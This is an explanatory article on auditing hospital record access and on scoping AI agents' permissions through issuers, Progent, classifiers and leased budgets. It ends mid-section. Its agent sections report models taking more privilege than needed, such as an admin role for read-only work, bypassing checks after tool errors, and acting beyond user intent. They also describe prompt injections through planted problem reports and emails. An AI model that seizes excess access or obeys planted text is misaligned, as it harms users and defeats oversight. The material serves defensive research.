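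When Yeng and colleagues used the software only to separate malicious days from all others, three methods reached a precision of 99.8%. That precision is unlikely to carry over to real snooping, because the simulated attackers were thieves using stolen credentials, who opened more records than legitimate staff and often ignored the normal order of work. A nurse who opens one neighbour's file during a busy shift leaves a log for the day that looks like any other. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* adds that researchers have not thoroughly examined practical matters such as setting a baseline for each role and adjusting thresholds to reduce false alarms.

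### Looking for a reason in the records

Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) describes a method that searches for evidence that an access was innocent, rather than for signs of guilt, and leaves the reviewer with the accesses it can't explain. The method relies on the fact that a hospital's own database usually contains the reason for an access. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record and the appointments table shows that Alice had an appointment with him, the appointment explains the access.

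The software looks for a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the employee. The shortest chains go through a single table, such as appointments. A longer one might run from Alice to her appointment with Dr Mike, then to the paediatrics department where he works, and then to Dr Dave, who also works there. An "explanation template" is a general form of such a chain that can apply to any patient and employee. The software can suggest templates by finding chains that occur often, and an administrator decides which ones make sense.

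Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. A few simple templates explained 90% of the accesses. But most accesses were by users returning to a record they had opened before, and one of the templates counted the earlier access as an explanation for the later one. For a user's first access to a patient's record, appointments, visits and documents that named the user explained only 11%.

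The main reason was that the hospital books an appointment with a doctor, but the nurses who work with that doctor also open the patient's record. The database did not list who worked with whom, so Fabbri and LeFevre inferred working groups from the log by clustering users who opened the same patients' records. One group clearly belonged to the cancer centre, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students training there that week. With these groups added, the method explained over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the log.

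To check that the software wasn't explaining accesses indiscriminately, the researchers mixed in an equal number of fake ones, each pairing a random user with a random patient. When the software used the broader working groups to explain first accesses, more than 90% of those it explained were real. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology data let it explain more first accesses, but with the same groups, the share that were real fell to 66%.

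Even with 94% of accesses explained, the remaining 6% of 4.5 million weekly accesses would come to about 270,000, which is far too many to check by hand. Many of these unexplained accesses are innocent. The department with the most was a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital, and the data did not record why each nurse had treated a patient. Fabbri and LeFevre (2012), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, later added patients' diagnoses as another source of explanations.

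The method can also wrongly clear real snooping. Random pairs are an easy test because a random employee rarely has any connection with a random patient, while snoopers choose people they know or work near. If our nurse's neighbour has an appointment with a doctor in her working group, the software will clear the nurse's access. The template for repeat accesses is riskier still. In the email trial, 313 of the 326 repeat offences involved a record that the employee had already opened improperly, and this template would have explained all 313. A hospital that uses it should at least check that the first access was explained by something else.

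### Why most alerts are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if misuse is rare. Suppose a hospital records 1,000,000 accesses in a month and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are improper. Its software flags 95% of the improper accesses and 2% of the proper ones. That produces 950 true alerts and, from the 999,000 proper accesses, 19,980 false ones. Fewer than 5% of the 20,930 alerts identify improper accesses.

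At ten minutes each, checking all the alerts would take about 3,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly 22 people. The reviewers would also see about 21 false alerts for each real one, and might well start to dismiss the real ones too.

The table shows what happens if the hospital improves different parts of the system. All of the numbers are invented.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
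|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Software flags all improper accesses | 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.8% |
| Software flags 0.2% of proper accesses instead of 2% | 950 | 1,998 | 32% |
| Software checks stated reasons against other records | 760 | 1,998 | 28% |
| Reviewers judge narrow grants instead of single accesses | 950 | 980 | 49% |

Nearly all of the review work comes from false alarms, so detecting every case of misuse would barely help. Cutting false alarms by 90% would help a great deal, but that may be hard to do by improving the software alone.

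One way to reduce false alerts is to have each user give a reason that software can compare with the staff rota, the appointment list or the bed register. The fourth row shows the result if this check clears 90% of the false alerts but also wrongly clears 20% of the true ones, because some snoopers will pick a reason that happens to fit. The reviewers lose 190 real cases but have about 18,000 fewer innocent ones to read, which is probably worthwhile if they could not have read every alert anyway.

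Asking staff for a reason works only if the reason contains something to check. A choice from a preset list, like most of the reasons in the Norwegian hospitals, gives a reviewer little to check. Fabbri and LeFevre also object that entering a reason for every access burdens staff heavily, which is why they tried to infer the reasons with software. A hospital could combine the two approaches and ask for a reason only when the software can't find one.

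Narrower grants help because the reviewer can judge grants instead of individual accesses. Suppose staff have no standing access and instead receive a grant for one patient's record for one stay. The million accesses might then fall under 50,000 grants. Suppose also that each of the 1,000 improper accesses needs its own grant, since a snooper has no proper reason to be in the record at all. Improper grants are then 2% of the total, twenty times the earlier rate. If the software is as accurate with grants as it was with accesses, it raises 950 true alerts and 980 false ones, so about half of the alerts are right.

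Some staff who want to snoop on a neighbour would never request access, because they would have to name the neighbour and give a reason. There would then be fewer true alerts, and a smaller share of alerts would be correct, but only because there was less misuse to find. A low hit rate may therefore mean either that the software is poor or that the hospital has already prevented most of the snooping.

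### Inspecting people who adapt

If a hospital can't check every alert and starts with the most serious kind, staff who know this can misuse access in ways that trigger a different kind. Researchers study this problem with audit games, mathematical models in which an auditor can make a limited number of inspections and a user responds to the auditor's policy.

In the version by Blocki and colleagues, the auditor can inspect only one of several possible violations. She sets the probability of inspecting each one and the level of punishment. The user learns these choices and picks the violation that benefits them most. If the auditor misses it, an outsider such as a journalist or regulator may discover it later, which harms the hospital more. The auditor looks for the policy that gives her the best outcome, given how the user will respond.

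In this model, the user already knows the policy, so the hospital loses nothing by publishing it. Blocki and colleagues count this as an advantage because a safeguard should not depend on secrecy. Publication may even help by making staff's estimates of the chance of review more accurate.

In a 2019 study using the Vanderbilt data, Yan and colleagues assigned gains and losses to each type of alert with an expert's help. A snooper who opens the record of someone with the same last name gains 400 points if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if somebody does. Snooping stops being worthwhile when the chance of an audit exceeds 400/2,400, or one in six.

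The hospital's rules raised about 461 alerts a day, and one of the budgets in the study was 50 audits a day. If reviewers first audit every alert of the most serious type, in which the employee and patient share a last name and an address and live within half a mile of each other, they use about 43 audits and have seven left for everything else. A snooper can then look up a cousin in another town at almost no risk. If reviewers instead spread the 50 audits evenly, each alert has about an 11% chance of an audit, which is too low to deter anyone under these payoffs. Deterring every type of snooping would take about 72 audits a day, with the threshold calculated separately for each type.

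Yan and colleagues propose deterring more snooping with the same number of audits by warning some users, at the moment of access, that the hospital may investigate. In the earlier example of accesses with a shared last name, suppose the hospital can audit 10% of them. Without warnings, users still expect to gain from snooping, because 10% is less than one in six. But if the hospital shows a warning on 60% of these accesses and limits its audits to those, a user who sees the warning faces a one in six chance of an audit, which is just enough to remove the expected gain. The hospital then stops 60% of this snooping with the same number of audits that previously stopped none.

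The other 40% get through without any risk of an audit, and a clever snooper might keep trying until no warning appears. Yan and colleagues answer that anyone who backs out after a warning has already revealed themselves, so the hospital can reserve a small part of its audit budget for people who come back.

In tests on the Vanderbilt logs, the warnings improved the auditor's expected score by 16% to 77%, depending on the budget, compared with the same approach without warnings. The score is calculated from the expert's numbers and assumes a hypothetical snooper who calculates perfectly. The tests used real alerts but did not measure whether real employees snooped less.

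Warnings can also deter staff who need the record. In three months of Vanderbilt's logs, users who saw a warning gave up 18.6% of the time. The model uses this as the rate at which honest users abandon their work. Some of them were presumably snoopers, whom the warning was meant to deter, but the two groups can't be separated in the logs. If deterring honest users does enough harm, the best policy in the model is to show no warnings.

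Later models relax some of the restrictions. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several inspections at once and a different punishment for each kind of violation. Most of this work still assumes that an auditor who inspects a violation will recognise it. In hospitals, recognising a violation is often the hard part, because an investigator may have only the employee's word for why she opened the file. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists "noisy or partial verification" among the problems its model leaves open.

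The models also depend on people weighing the risks and rewards of misuse. Someone who sells records for months probably does this, at least roughly, but the UCLA assistant who looked up celebrities out of boredom on the night shift probably did not. That assistant might have responded better to an on-screen reminder than to a carefully chosen audit rate.

### What review cannot undo

In the email trial, the hospital flagged the access and sent its warning on the same day, which is about as fast as after-the-fact review gets. By then, all 219 recipients had already seen what they were looking for, though the warning may have kept dozens of them from looking again.

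Catching misuse after the first access prevents more harm when the harm builds up over repeated visits. If an employee returns to a patient's record every week to follow a long illness, catching her after the first visit prevents most of the intrusion. If she opens a file once to find out whether her neighbour is HIV-positive, she learns it on that visit, and disciplining her afterwards can't undo that.

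Deterrence can prevent the first look only when the person expects to suffer the penalty. A thief with a stolen password expects somebody else's name to appear in the log. An employee who is about to leave has less to lose, and one who can sell the records for a high price may accept the risk. For these people, p × F can stay below b no matter how well the hospital reviews its logs.

To protect a record from them, a hospital has to stop them from opening it. Blocking access or requiring a second person's approval will sometimes delay care, but it may be justified for a psychiatric file or a genetic test, where a single reading can cause most of the harm.

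## How an AI agent could receive narrow grants for declared subtasks

Our nurse has broad rights partly because nobody has time to work out a new set for every patient. An AI agent's job usually starts with a written instruction, which software can turn into a list of rights for that job only. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that this removes the reason companies settled for giving rights to roles instead of tasks. In a report that followed an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe least privilege for agents as an area of emerging consensus. They want an agent's rights to cover only its current task, change as the task changes, and expand only with explicit authorisation.

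### A coding task from request to expiry

Suppose a developer maintains a calendar app whose code is in a public repository, a store of files that anyone can read. Her company also has private repositories, including one for payroll. The app's build, the automatic process that turns the code into a working program, has started to fail, and she asks a coding agent to fix it. At first, the agent can read only the public list of reported problems. It can reach the code only through its tools, so it needs a grant even for a public repository.

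The agent declares its first subtask, reading the app's code to find out why the build fails. It sends this and the rights it wants to the issuer, a program outside the model. The issuer checks the request against the developer's original instruction and the company's ceiling, neither of which the agent can change. The request fits the instruction, which was to repair the app's build, and stays within the ceiling, which forbids deleting repositories or changing who has access to them. The issuer therefore creates a credential that lets the agent read that one repository for 20 minutes.

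The issuer gives the credential to the tool that fetches files, so the model never has to handle it. When the agent calls the tool, the tool presents the credential to the service that hosts the code, and the service returns the file. If the agent tries to edit the file or open the payroll repository, the service refuses because the credential covers neither action. This refusal doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

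After six minutes, the agent finds an outdated setting. It declares a second subtask, to change that setting, and the issuer compares the request with the instruction and the ceiling. The agent gets the right to write to the repository, saves the fix and gives both rights back. If it didn't, they would lapse anyway. The log lists each declared subtask next to the tool calls the agent made under it, so a reviewer can check whether they match.

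The declared subtask can be more useful than the ticket number an administrator types into PIM, because the issuer can compare it with an instruction that the agent didn't write. But the comparison becomes difficult when the task requires something the developer didn't expect. For example, if the build fails because of a change in a private library that the app uses, the agent has a good reason to read that library's repository, even though it isn't in the instruction.

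An attacker could trigger a very similar request by posting a false problem report that places the cause in the payroll repository. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads while working. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that honest and malicious requests for more rights arrive through the same channel. An issuer that accepts both may expose everyone's salary, but the build stays broken if it refuses them.

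### Why the issuer sits outside the model

It is hard to depend on a language model to restrain itself, because small changes in wording can alter what it does and planted text can redirect it. A simpler design that gave the model a broad credential and told it to use only the rights each subtask needs would rely on that restraint. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) therefore treats the model and everything it reads as potentially hostile. The only trusted parts are the issuer, the services that enforce credentials, the stored limits and a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

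In older "capability" systems, a program holds its own credentials and passes on narrower ones when it delegates work. In Noyan's view, nobody should trust a language model to do that. A model can help work out which rights a task needs, as long as it can't issue the credentials.

The issuer also has to make access decisions repeatedly. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for authorising each tool call instead of giving the agent one broad credential at the start. The system would check whose authority the agent is using, for which task and within what limits. A call that reads a file and a call that deletes a database would then get separate decisions, even if the same agent makes them a minute apart.

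The limits should be tighter for actions that nobody can undo. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, give deleting a database and sending an external email as examples, and contrast them with drafting an email. They also stress that delegation transfers authority as well as tasks. If our coding agent passes part of the job to a helper agent, the helper should not get rights the coding agent couldn't have obtained. Parkinson and colleagues handle this by making helpers share the limits of the agent that started them.

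Like the service that creates temporary administrator accounts, the issuer in this design has a lot of power. But it can be a fairly small program with precise rules, which makes it much easier to check than a language model. Parkinson and colleagues suggest formal verification, in which software searches every possible sequence of requests up to a certain length for one that breaks the rules. They leave building and verifying such an issuer to future work.

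### Credentials that the issuer does not control

An issuer can limit only the credentials it issues. Suppose the developer connected the agent to the code-hosting service GitHub some months ago, using a classic personal access token, a long-lived credential that works like a password for programs. According to Parkinson and colleagues, such a token with GitHub's "repo" scope lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can reach. An agent summarising the problem reports in one repository needs only two tools, both read-only.

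If the tool still has the developer's token, the issuer's narrow grant restricts very little. The issuer may allow the agent to read only the calendar app for 20 minutes, but if the agent requests the payroll repository, the tool will use the developer's token to open it. Security researchers call the tool a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of a requester that should not have that authority for this operation.

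Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack from 2025 that exploited this kind of access. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read that public repository would have prevented the attack. But it would have been too narrow if the user's next job involved changing code, which explains why people choose broad tokens.

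The company therefore has to find every other route by which the agent can act. The agent may find credentials in a tool's settings or in files on the developer's computer, or it may use a token that a tool saved earlier. Parkinson and colleagues call this requirement "coverage soundness" and consider it the most demanding assumption in their proposal. All their guarantees fail if the agent can reach a credential that the issuer doesn't know about.

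Isolation helps with credentials on the agent's own machine. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex coding agents run in isolated environments, where network access is off by default and the agent can edit only the files in its workspace. They also cite Anthropic's argument that an agent needs limits on both files and network access, because a compromised agent can use unrestricted access to one to get around limits on the other. Isolation does not fix a remote tool that holds too many rights, so the company has to replace that tool's credential with a narrower one.

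GitHub already offers a suitable replacement, a one-hour token limited to the repositories and permissions an application names in its request. That is three times as long as the 20 minutes our agent received. For a shorter grant, either GitHub has to check during use whether the token is still valid, or a separate program between the agent and GitHub has to block calls after 20 minutes. With either method, revocation takes some time, and a call already in progress may finish after the grant ends.

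### What current standards support

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. This figure comes from the company that created the protocol. Downloads also don't show how many people use MCP's authorisation features.

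Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version, covers much of the grant procedure. It builds on OAuth, the standard behind "Log in with Google" buttons. If our agent calls a tool server without a credential, the server rejects the call and specifies the required scope, a label such as "files:read" for a set of rights. The agent's software then contacts an authorisation server, which can ask the developer to approve the request in a browser. If she agrees, the authorisation server issues an access token, which the software sends with every call.

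The authorisation server issues each token for one tool server. Tool servers must reject tokens issued for any other server, and they must not pass tokens on. A calendar tool therefore can't use the token it receives at the company's bank.

If the agent later needs to change a file, the tool server refuses again and names the required scope, "files:write". This is close to asking for a grant when a subtask needs it. But the protocol advises the agent's software to request the new scope along with all those it requested before, so that it keeps any rights it might still need. By the end of a long job, the token may include every right the agent has needed. Under least privilege, the agent would instead give up its reading rights once it had finished reading.

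The protocol's authorisation text also has no field for a declared subtask, so a scope shows what kind of right the agent wants but not why. A company could add its own step to compare the request with the user's instruction, because the protocol lets whoever runs the authorisation server decide how it works. The same server could refuse to renew rights from finished subtasks, although some tools might then ask for permission more often.

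Authorisation is optional in MCP, and tools that run on the developer's own computer usually bypass it. Under the specification, they should take credentials from their environment, in practice often a long-lived token in a settings file. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have tools with standing access that its issuer doesn't control.

Bengio and colleagues describe an MCP extension that lets companies with many agents use their existing identity system to govern which tools an agent may reach on a user's behalf. This sets a useful outer limit, but it restricts access by tool rather than by subtask. Tabata (2026) adds in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the authorisation relationships may cross several systems and organisations. A company may therefore have to rely on limits that somebody else enforces.

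### Narrowing automatically and widening with approval

Standards don't specify how the issuer decides what a subtask needs. Progent, a system built by Shi and colleagues, lets a language model propose the rules but restricts what the model can change. Its policy lists the tool calls an agent may make, including details such as the recipient of a message. A separate program checks each call against the list and blocks any that the list doesn't allow.

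The model writes the first version from the user's instruction, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that a proposed policy P′ would allow. Progent applies the update automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbids. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, tests whether this holds for every possible tool call. If the new policy allows even one extra call, it needs approval, no matter how many others it removes.

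In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. One task is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent needs approval to read emails and post messages. Once the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", Progent automatically limits messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Forwarding it would require permission to send email, so the solver flags the change as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

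Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

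The researchers set Progent to accept every expansion, as a careless user might, so the headline result is weak evidence about the approval step. Without any updates, the first policy cut the attack rate to 2.5%, accounting for about 96% of the total reduction. This is encouraging for narrow grants because it suggests that a model can work out most of the necessary rights from a trusted instruction. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the attack rate fell to zero.

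Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so approval might not take much of the user's time. Everyday tasks in a company may need more expansions, especially if the instruction is as vague as "fix the build". The next section considers how well people make approval decisions.

Progent can't prevent an agent from misusing rights that its task needs. If our coding agent has permission to change a file in the calendar app's code, a planted instruction could lead it to add a security hole to that file. The rules would allow the call because it uses the permitted tool, repository and file. Progent also assumes that the user's own instruction is honest, and it doesn't control what the agent writes in its replies.

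### Predicting rights from the task text

Noyan sets the whole grant before the agent starts. Each department has role limits on the rights its agents may hold. A text classifier reads the task description and predicts which rights the task needs. Fixed rules then remove risky combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy lets that department combine them. The agent gets a right only if the role limits, the classifier and the rules all allow it.

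To test the design, Noyan used 600 synthetic task prompts for six departments of an invented company. Each prompt had a label listing which of 15 possible rights it needed. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 prompts and tested it on the other 100.

Each of the 15 rights has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and the weights total 31. Weighted exposure is similar to the earlier exposure formula, but leaves out time. Role limits alone remove 27.9% of the weighted exposure that would result from giving every agent all 15 rights, and adding the classifier raises this to 84.4%. Role limits are the fairer baseline, because few companies would knowingly give an agent every right they have. The classifier removes 78.3% of the exposure that remains under role limits.

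The main drawback is that the classifier withholds at least one necessary right in 21% of the test tasks, or 23% when the role limits also apply. The agent must then ask for more rights or fail. Before running the experiments, Noyan had decided that a usable system should withhold necessary rights in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, which means that few of the rights it grants are unnecessary. None of the settings met both conditions.

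A classifier that grants rights more freely would not solve the problem. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model, in the same role. In the main comparison, it withheld a necessary right in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the specialised classifier. Some of the errors come from overly broad rights. A single right to read the database, whether or not the data are sensitive, accounts for about a third of the weighted over-granting. Noyan expects splitting such rights to help more than improving the classifier.

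#### Why exposure removed is not harm prevented

The 84.4% figure is the share of rights, by weight, that the system takes away, including ones the task needs. It is not the share of attacks the system stops. A system that granted nothing would therefore score 100%. The classifier alone scores 84.2%, and role limits add the last 0.2 points only because they remove a necessary right from two tasks.

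The rights that remain can still do serious damage. On average, the system leaves each task with rights that have a total weight of 4.85, of which only about 0.53 is unnecessary. The agent needs the rest for its work, but an attacker would often want those rights too. An agent that has to read customer records to answer a complaint can also leak them, however well the classifier works.

The test included no attacks, because every prompt described a legitimate task. Noyan warns that an attacker who can alter the task description could make the classifier grant too much access. Progent's benchmark results are therefore better evidence about security, while Noyan's show more clearly how often narrow grants interfere with ordinary work.

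### Leases paid from a budget

Parkinson and colleagues would have the agent draw on a budget to get extra rights. It starts with a small baseline of rights that use none of the budget, and its owner sets an envelope, the most it can hold without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the agent can lease a right for a limited time. Each lease uses up the budget while it lasts, and the budget slowly refills. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every leased right. The agent cannot lease any right above the company's ceiling, however much budget it has.

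Charging for access is an older idea. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed risk tokens for access to intelligence documents, and later researchers designed similar budgets for employees. One concern was that people would find it tiring to weigh a price before every action. Parkinson and colleagues argue that software doesn't have this problem. They propose showing the model the price of each option so that it can choose a cheaper one or return rights it no longer needs.

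The price per minute of a set of leased rights is:

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ)

Here w is the power of each right, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of properties. The main forbidden combination comes from Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which says that an agent should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world in the same session. The value of s is 1.5 if the agent has one of these three properties and 3 if it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

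The paper's worked example is a build fix much like our developer's. The agent has already read public problem reports, which are untrusted input, so s is 1.5 and reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository affects the outside world, so s rises to 3, and reading and writing together would cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent asks for the right to write six minutes after its first request, so h for that right is about 1.2, which brings the total to 14 units a minute.

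If the agent reads for six minutes, then holds both rights for six minutes and returns them, it pays:

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

If it requests both rights at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes, it pays:

20 × 12 = 240 units

Most of the saving comes from returning the rights early. An agent that took both rights at the start but returned them after 12 minutes would use 144 units, saving 96 of the 147. Reading before writing saves the other 51, which would be 63 without the 12-unit surcharge for making two requests. The surcharge is meant to discourage bursts of suspicious requests, but it also slightly penalises an agent that asks for rights only when it needs them.

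Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in this example to show how the prices work, and no agent responded to those prices. A real model might ignore them, or it might avoid paying for rights it needs and leave the build broken. The researchers say the central question for future research is how real models would respond.

The budget limits the agent's total exposure even if the prices don't affect the model's behavior. Over any period, the leased rights, weighted by power and time, can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and anything the owner adds. This assumes that the issuer controls every credential, and delays in revoking access add a little exposure beyond the limit.

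That limit can still be generous. In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. Reading one private repository uses a little over 3 units a minute, so an agent could renew the lease every hour and keep the right all day without running out. This is close to standing access, as it is when an administrator activates her role every morning. An attacker who controls the agent could also use up the budget and stop legitimate work.

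| | Progent | Noyan | Leased budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rights | A model writes rules from the user's instruction | A classifier predicts rights from the task text, within role limits | The owner sets a small baseline |
| Getting more rights | An approver accepts the expansion | The agent asks a person, or the task fails | The agent pays, or asks the owner if the budget is too low |
| Losing rights | Updates narrow the rules, with no fixed time limit | The grant lasts for the task | Each lease expires, and the agent can end it early |
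| Evidence | Fewer successful attacks on two benchmarks | Less exposure on 100 synthetic tasks, but many under-grants | An illustrative simulation |

A company could combine these methods by having a classifier or language model set the starting rights, using Progent's check to identify any expansion, and giving each grant an expiry time. Setting the starting rights from a trusted instruction has the strongest support, because both Progent's and Noyan's tests favor it. Adding prices to this combination would be experimental.

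### What an agent has read outlasts the grant

Expiry works well for permissions to act. Once an agent's write access to code lapses, it can't make any more changes. Expiry works less well for read access, because the files the agent has already opened remain in its context, the text the model works from. The agent can still copy them into an email or a public file if it has write access there. A 20-minute limit therefore offers little protection for a secret that the agent can read in seconds.

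Hospitals have the same problem with what staff remember, but a company can delete an agent's context when the job ends. It also has to delete any saved memory and temporary copies, or the next job may start with the same information.

Parkinson and colleagues propose attaching restrictions to the agent's session instead of to each right. The issuer records whether the agent has held rights involving untrusted input, sensitive data or a way to affect the outside world, and keeps that record after the rights expire. Helper agents inherit the record. The session ends only when someone discards the agent's context. The agent can't clear the record by requesting a new session, because the issuer creates one only when the owner starts a task.

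In their second simulated example, an agent is summarising public problem reports when a planted instruction tells it to collect private code and publish it. The agent starts leasing read access to private repositories, one a minute. Four minutes in, it asks to propose a change to a public repository, where anyone could read it. The issuer refuses because the session already combines untrusted input with sensitive data. The agent keeps leasing until it has read access to eight private repositories and too little budget left for a ninth. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight leases.

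The agent then tries again to publish. It can no longer read private repositories, so an issuer that checked only current rights might grant the request. This issuer still denies it because the session record hasn't changed. The ceiling and the session record together prevented the leak, since the budget had let the agent keep access to each private repository for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read a lot of code.

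The method depends on correct labels. If someone wrongly labels a web tool as unable to send data out, the issuer will allow the combination it is supposed to prevent. The method also can't follow information that the agent passes to an unrelated system. Some other defences track individual pieces of data more precisely, but Shi and colleagues note that these can require companies to label data sources in advance or redesign the agent.

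Session restrictions can also block legitimate work, because they count rights the agent has held even if it never used them. Noyan found a similar problem when the rules against risky combinations applied to a department's full role limits, without the classifier. The rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which would not have used both of the rights the rules kept apart. Leasing each right only when a subtask needs it should make these blocks less common.

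Our developer would still run into this block if the fault in the calendar app came from the private library. Once the agent had read both the public problem reports and the private code, it could not save a fix to the public repository in the same session. The developer could approve that one change as an exception. She could also get a description of the fix that contained no private code and start a new session with only that description, but the agent would be blocked again if it opened the library in that session.

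## Whether agents ask for the right access, and who should approve it

The issuer can confine an agent to the rights it grants, but it still relies on the agent to ask honestly for no more than it needs and to use the grant only for the subtask it declared. Many of the agents researchers have tested sought more power than they needed, especially after something went wrong. Approvers are supposed to catch this, but people who answer permission prompts all day seem to catch very little.

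### Four ways a request can fail

Suppose a support worker at an online shop asks an agent to find out why a customer, Anna Berg, paid twice for one order in March. The shop's database holds the names, addresses and payments of 40,000 customers. The agent needs to read only Anna's payments for that month.

An agent may ask for more access than it needs, such as the whole database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company. Someone asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check caught the mismatch.

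The agent may also give a wrong reason by mistake. If the shop has two customers named Anna Berg, the agent could request the wrong one's payments and describe them as the ones it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

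Malicious text can also supply the agent's reason for requesting access, as the false problem report did in the coding example. A fraudster's complaint about the double payment might claim that the fault affects every account, and the agent would repeat this claim when it requested the whole database. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, so the agent offers little protection against malicious text.

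Finally, the agent may make a proper request and then use the access for something else. It reads Anna's payments, as it said it would, and then pastes them into a message to an outside payment company that might know more.

An approver can catch the first failure by comparing the request with the task. To catch the wrong Anna, the approver needs an independent fact, such as the order number, and to catch the planted reason, they need to check what the support worker originally asked. No approver can catch the fourth failure, because nothing is wrong with the request. Narrow scope limits the damage, and a later review may find the failure.

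An agent could also lie to get access. To the approver, this would look much like a planted reason, since both explanations sound plausible but aren't the real one. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. Its incident log instead contained overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

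*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents use more privilege than a task requires. Each of its 544 scenarios has a user's task and six tools. Three tools are ordinary, and three have higher privileges, such as writing directly to a database or skipping an approval step. Any one of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege tool.

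To find realistic settings, the researchers rated 3,600 existing software tools by how much harm their permissions could do. They chose eight areas of work with many powerful tools, including healthcare, databases and government, and generated new tasks and tools for each. Software removed near-duplicates and any scenario whose wording made one kind of tool look better. The researchers then kept only the scenarios in which two language models both judged that every tool could do the task, and two human reviewers checked those.

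An agent had up to five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and a second call worked. The powerful tools worked on the first call. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried every ordinary one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

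GPT-5.2 made most of its over-privileged choices after ordinary tools had failed. Of the 53 choices, five were its first action, 13 came after one ordinary tool had failed, and 35 came after two had. In another case, a small model had to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unavailable and returned a message with an instruction to retry, but the model switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment checks.

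The agents in this study chose among tools they already had, so the study doesn't directly measure what they would request from an issuer. But an agent that picks the administrator's tool after a temporary error will probably ask for administrator rights in the same situation. An issuer should therefore scrutinize requests for wider access more closely when they follow a failure, even though some of them will be legitimate.

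Yang and colleagues also tested ways to reduce over-privileged choices. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. In one Qwen model, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling the agent to follow least privilege reduced these choices, but it worked less well after tools had failed.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers rewarded a model for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised it for turning to a powerful one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. However, in both the training and the test, ordinary tools failed once and then worked. The model may have learned to expect this, but real tools can stay broken for hours.

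### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026, adding a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and an explanation of the labels. This partly tests the idea behind leased budgets, since the agent saw each tool's cost score, but using a tool didn't deduct anything from a budget.

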